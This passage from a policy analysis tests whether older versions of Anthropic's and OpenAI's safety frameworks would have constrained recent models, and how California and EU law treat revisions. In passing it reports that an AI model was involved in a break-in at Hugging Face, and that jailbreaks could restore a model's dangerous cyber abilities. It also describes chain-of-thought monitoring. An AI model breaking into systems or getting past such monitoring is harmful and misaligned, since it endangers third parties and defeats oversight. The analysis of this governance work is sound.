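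Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and it promised further reports. Those steps comply with version 3.4 but would not have been enough under version 2.2.

Anthropic's business plan also makes a slowdown seem unlikely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He described its core plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, and noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without this plan. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to stop at about the point where the plan began to work.

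### Would the 2023 rule have blocked Astra?

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days meant it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training, with systems that read the model's chain of thought and can prompt staff to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, with its strongest cyber functions restricted.

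Astra might have been only High under the 2023 definition, because OpenAI lowered the threshold for one of the two Critical criteria in 2025. If Astra met the unchanged criterion, which is planning and carrying out a novel attack given a general goal, it would have been Critical under both versions.

The difference matters for development because the 2023 text required sufficient safeguards by the time a model reached Critical. OpenAI was still introducing some of its controls on 7 August, so they were late if Astra already had the ability. OpenAI would also have had to limit itself to work that made the model safer until it could reasonably assure itself that it was safe to go further. Its actual pause in August covered only activities that did not meet the new controls, though it also paused some frontier reinforcement learning later that month.

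OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks unless told to. Astra had no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but so soon after it, OpenAI would have needed strong evidence that Astra was different from the model involved. Monitoring could help catch a dangerous action but would not show that the model had no tendency to attempt one. The evidence requirement might have been harder to meet than the release rule.

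The halt that the 2025 text required would have been easier to end, because OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced in August were the missing safeguards.

The 2023 release rule required a model to score Medium or below with safeguards on. In cybersecurity, a Medium model can still more than double the speed at which skilled attackers do important tasks. It cannot develop high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan.

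A restricted version of Astra could therefore have scored Medium while remaining useful to security professionals. But OpenAI had to test the worst known case, which should include known jailbreaks. If one of them restored Astra's ability to attack hardened systems, the model would have failed.

| Version released | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Public version, with no known way to restore High cyber abilities | Release allowed | Release allowed if OpenAI judges the remaining risk sufficiently low |
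| Public version, with a known jailbreak that restores them | No release | The same, and monitoring may make up for the jailbreak |
| Full version for trusted testers | Depends on whether restricted access counts | Restricted access can count as a safeguard |

The 2023 text contradicts itself on the case in the last row. OpenAI said that restricting a model to trusted parties might be an effective way to lower its score, but also that it would calculate the score by repeating the same tests on the model with its safeguards on. Restricting access does not change how well a model performs on a hacking test, so the full version of Astra would still have scored High or Critical. OpenAI could have released it only by basing the score on the risk from the people with access instead of on the model's test results.

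On the available evidence, the 2023 rule might have delayed Astra's public release but would not necessarily have prevented it. OpenAI abolished the Medium level in 2025, so its current framework does not produce the score needed to determine this.

### What the wording alone could not settle

Once a comparison of texts has shown that an obligation weakened, applying both texts to a real model shows whether the change affects what the developer must do. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy weakened or removed eleven obligations, but only about five matter to the November determination: the burden of proof, the description of future safeguards, ASL-4 security, the argument about misaligned goals and the promise to stop. Dropping nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy made no difference to this case.

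Applying the rules to a real model can also narrow a disagreement that the texts leave open. OpenAI's two release rules are not comparable in general, but for the public version of Astra the comparison depends largely on whether anyone knew a jailbreak that restored its most dangerous abilities, which OpenAI could find out by testing the model.

Comparing the texts also doesn't show where a developer still does what an old rule required. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, yet the company limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations partly because attackers could misuse its cyber abilities. Version 1.0 would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. If Mythos 5.2 is such a model, Anthropic now restricts access by choice, whereas the old rule would have obliged it to protect the model against misuse.

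### Would the old rules have held?

Anthropic might have amended version 2.2 before November. It revised the research threshold twice between April and July 2026, and the older policy did not prevent similar edits. But Anthropic would have had to publish the new text by its effective date, so the public could have seen the company change the rule as it approached the threshold. OpenAI could also have rewritten its 2023 framework before releasing Astra.

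Both companies could also have interpreted their rules leniently. Version 2.2 made Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation". That officer could have decided that an expectation about future models triggered no duty until such a model existed. Anthropic could also have invoked its exception for when rivals were careless, provided it acknowledged the overall risk.

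The superseded versions show what Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to do, but either company might have broken its promise. GovAI doubted that Anthropic would pause in practice, and critics said OpenAI had never carried out some of the tests it promised in 2023.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic might never have declared the threshold met, and this possibility is the hardest to rule out. The declaration required little of the company under version 3.4, but under version 2.2 it could have meant withdrawing its newest models while it was trying to sell shares. Anthropic announced its judgement that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4 only two weeks before it replaced version 2.2, though this does not show that the consequences influenced the decision. In November, it also had reason to tell investors about a material risk, whatever its safety policy required.

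OpenAI declared a threshold crossed, but it could itself end the resulting halt in development. Anthropic would have needed to build protection against the world's most capable states, which gave it a much stronger reason to find the evidence inconclusive.

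## What do existing laws require when a framework is revised?

California and the European Union both expect developers to explain changes to their frameworks, but neither forbids them from weakening one. California also requires the largest developers to follow their published frameworks. This gives those developers a stronger reason to rewrite an inconvenient commitment, since breaking it is now illegal.

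### California's duty to give reasons

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects these developers' frameworks must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the developers' internal use of their models.

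*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law) requires a company that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". Companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification". Anthropic called its 2025 footnote on insiders a minor revision, and a company could argue that a similar edit is not material and needs no justification. SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a company to offer evidence or show that no narrower change would have worked. A company could probably justify a revision just by saying that its rivals do less, if that were true.

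The deadline for explaining a change also comes after the change. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a certain model. On its face, SB 53 lets the developer delete that rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and explain the change by 31 March. The developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner. Anthropic's promise to publish a new policy by the date it takes effect is stricter than the law.

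Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

SB 53 limits which subjects a developer can drop from its framework. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A framework that ignored nuclear weapons would be hard to reconcile with this definition. But a developer could keep the subject and replace a firm safeguard with a vague one. Election manipulation isn't in the definition, so OpenAI could have removed persuasion from its framework without going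 below this minimum.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

Developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to attach a changelog to every update of their safety framework, explaining how and why it changed. They must also give the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, an unredacted copy within five business days. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as that summary, and promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update.

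Under the Code, a framework should also be state of the art, which is the closest either regime comes to banning developers from weakening their frameworks. But the benchmark is the best current practice, not the developer's previous text. If every leading developer dropped its pause commitment, a framework without one might still count as state of the art.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it applied to none of the revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. New York modelled the final version closely on California's law, which suggests that it also requires developers to give reasons for a revision but allows them to weaken the framework. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures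 as a transparency bill. That label suggests that SB 315 would require disclosure rather than ban weaker frameworks, but it's unclear whether developers would have to give reasons.

### One framework for the law and one for the company

Anthropic announced a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that this framework would meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations, and that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and reflect its own view of best practice. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework.

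The companies have a reasonable case for separate definitions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which is far above California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also wants to keep the RSP focused on its most central measures instead of adding every legal obligation. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike its legal framework, doesn't depend on how much computation a model used.

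However, a company could put both sets of definitions in one document, as Google DeepMind appears to do. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI staff member, calls the split unnecessary.

SB 53's duties apply to the framework a company adopts to comply with the law, so Anthropic can delete a promise from the RSP without having to justify the change to California, as long as its compliance framework stays the same. Anthropic also can't be fined simply for breaking the RSP, although the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would cover what the company says about its conduct.

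A company with only one framework has less leeway. If Google relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, it had to publish a justification by 17 May for any material change it made in April 2026. The April version was the first that Google released without a press release, and its changelog doesn't mention that Google replaced a yearly update with a yearly review. Google might answer that this change was not material.

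Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the split as evidence that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real". He warns that companies could satisfy future rules on risk reports only on paper. The two documents show how a company can limit what a disclosure law covers, though they don't prove bad faith, since Anthropic announced the arrangement openly.

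### Which text is the baseline?

A developer with two frameworks must satisfy both, so deleting a duty from one lowers protection only if the other doesn't impose the same duty. A coder should therefore compare the combined duties of both frameworks before and after the revision.

This changes part of the case against version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). That version dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks and contained no replacement, but the compliance framework had covered all three since December 2025. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, the compliance framework now also covers harmful manipulation, which the RSP does not.

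If the compliance framework protects against these risks as strongly as version 2.2 of the RSP did, two of the eleven losses no longer count. With equal weights, version 3.0 then scores 7 − 9 = −2 instead of −4 and still fails. It also still fails the justified test. The compliance framework may adequately replace the RSP's coverage of the three risks, but Anthropic gave no reason for removing them from the RSP, and its description of that framework includes nothing like the promise to pause.

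A combined baseline needs dated copies of both Anthropic's RSP and its compliance framework, but Zhu could not find earlier versions of the compliance framework. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic, when it removed a duty from the RSP, also removed it from the compliance framework or had just added it there.

### What SB 53 required of version 3.0

Version 3.0 of the RSP, the largest rewrite in the policy's history, took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force. If the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework under SB 53, the company would have had to justify the changes by 26 March. On Anthropic's account, this duty did not apply because the company had already assigned that role to its compliance framework. A footnote in version 3.0 repeats that separate documents deal with SB 53, but the policy also says that it "may serve some regulatory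 requirements", so the separation is not quite complete.

Anthropic published its reasons anyway, and on time. The policy's introduction sets out the collective-action argument, and the changelog links to a longer announcement. The changelog entry is only two sentences long, whereas the entry for version 2.0 explains about a dozen changes one by one.

Those reasons would probably have satisfied SB 53. The statute requires "a justification for that modification", in the singular, and a company could reasonably treat a complete rewrite as one modification. The silence on nuclear, radiological and cyber risks might then also have complied. The justified test is much more demanding because it requires evidence, necessity and a substitute for each loss.

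In its December 2025 post about the compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that making voluntary transparency practices legally required meant developers could not abandon them "quietly". The word "quietly" was accurate, because SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to give up its pause commitment publicly, as it did two months later, even if the law had covered the RSP.

### A duty to justify or a ban on weakening?

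The next table imagines that each rule had applied to the companies' voluntary frameworks from the start.

| Change | Would a duty to justify have made a difference? | What could the developer have done under a ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lengthens its testing interval (2024) | No, it gave a reason | Add thorough tests and keep short ones every three months |
| Anthropic widens its exception for careless rivals (2024) | Yes, its changelog gave no reason | Keep the narrow emergency exception |
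| OpenAI removes persuasion (2025) | Probably not, it gave a brief reason | Clarify the High threshold without raising it |
| OpenAI makes outside audits optional (2025) | Yes, its changelog omitted the change | Keep the audits |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (2026) | No, it gave reasons at length | Stop, or use the existing exception for careless rivals |

A duty to justify changes would have produced a few more explanations. It might also have deterred a change or two, because a company that has to write down why it no longer promises audits may decide to keep the promise. But it wouldn't have stopped a company willing to explain itself, and the most important change in the table is one of the best explained.

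A ban would have stopped all five, along with small losses in otherwise good updates. The developers could still have published the improvements without the losses. Google, for instance, could have raised its security standard in April 2026 without loosening any testing rules.

How heavily a ban burdens a developer depends on what is wrong with the old promise. If a test has become useless, the developer wastes a few days running it alongside a better one. The burden is far greater if the promise is impossible to keep. Suppose a company had firmly committed to SL5 security before training a certain kind of model. RAND considers SL5 unachievable at present, so under a ban the company could not train the model, while a rival that had promised nothing could go ahead. Under a duty to justify, the company would cite RAND and publish a lower standard.

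A ban would therefore be hardest on the developers that promised most, which gives developers an obvious reason to promise less. More than a year before Anthropic published version 3.0, Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that they should instead publish rough commitments and keep revising them, because waiting for mature research could take decades. He compared early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it, and said policymakers should encourage this approach. He suggested that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

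This is a good argument against freezing a developer's first guesses about tests, but a weaker one for dropping safeguards, because a product can go through many versions without getting less safe. A company that weakened its framework every six months would still do well on the first of Karnofsky's two measures.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed legislation could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency first. A ban on weakening frameworks would have a similar problem, because it would legally bind companies to rules they wrote when they knew least about the risks.

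### Who would judge?

SB 53 does not assign anyone to judge whether a company's justification for revising its framework is adequate. The Attorney General can act if a company publishes nothing, misleads the public or breaks its framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. Even those audits would have checked whether a company followed its own protocol, so a company could have passed after weakening it.

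A ban would need a judge with more expertise. Of the 22 obligations compared for version 3.0, the direction of change was unclear for four, and a company facing a penalty would dispute many of the others. A court can handle a dispute over a postponed vehicle ban more easily than one over whether a specialist-level biology threshold is higher than the threshold it replaced. The AI Office is better placed than a court to judge such changes because it receives unredacted frameworks and can build up technical staff.

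Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. The same third parties could also rule on revisions, forbidding any weakening by default and granting exceptions to developers that meet the conditions of the justified test. A company that had promised SL5 could then be released from that promise by producing the required evidence, and the exception would not extend to every other company.

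A much smaller reform would be to have California's 30-day period run before a change takes effect rather than after. A developer would publish the new text and the reasons for it, then keep following the old rule for a month. The developer would still make the decision, but critics could respond while the old safeguard was in force.

### Do the 2026 proposals contain a floor?

Anthropic's main proposals would regulate models more strictly but would not restrict how developers revise their frameworks. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, is a plan for government action. Its opening summary lists duties to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and be accountable to the government. The Decoder reports that the plan would let an agency block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk.

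In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. None, as he lists them, is a rule about revisions. His call for "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, refers to letting states pass stricter laws than the federal government, not to revisions.

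One part of the plan could make a ban on weakening frameworks less necessary. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing their models further. A company could not change a legal threshold by rewriting its own framework. The threshold would also bind a developer that had never promised anything, whereas a ban on weakening would hold that developer only to its weak first version.
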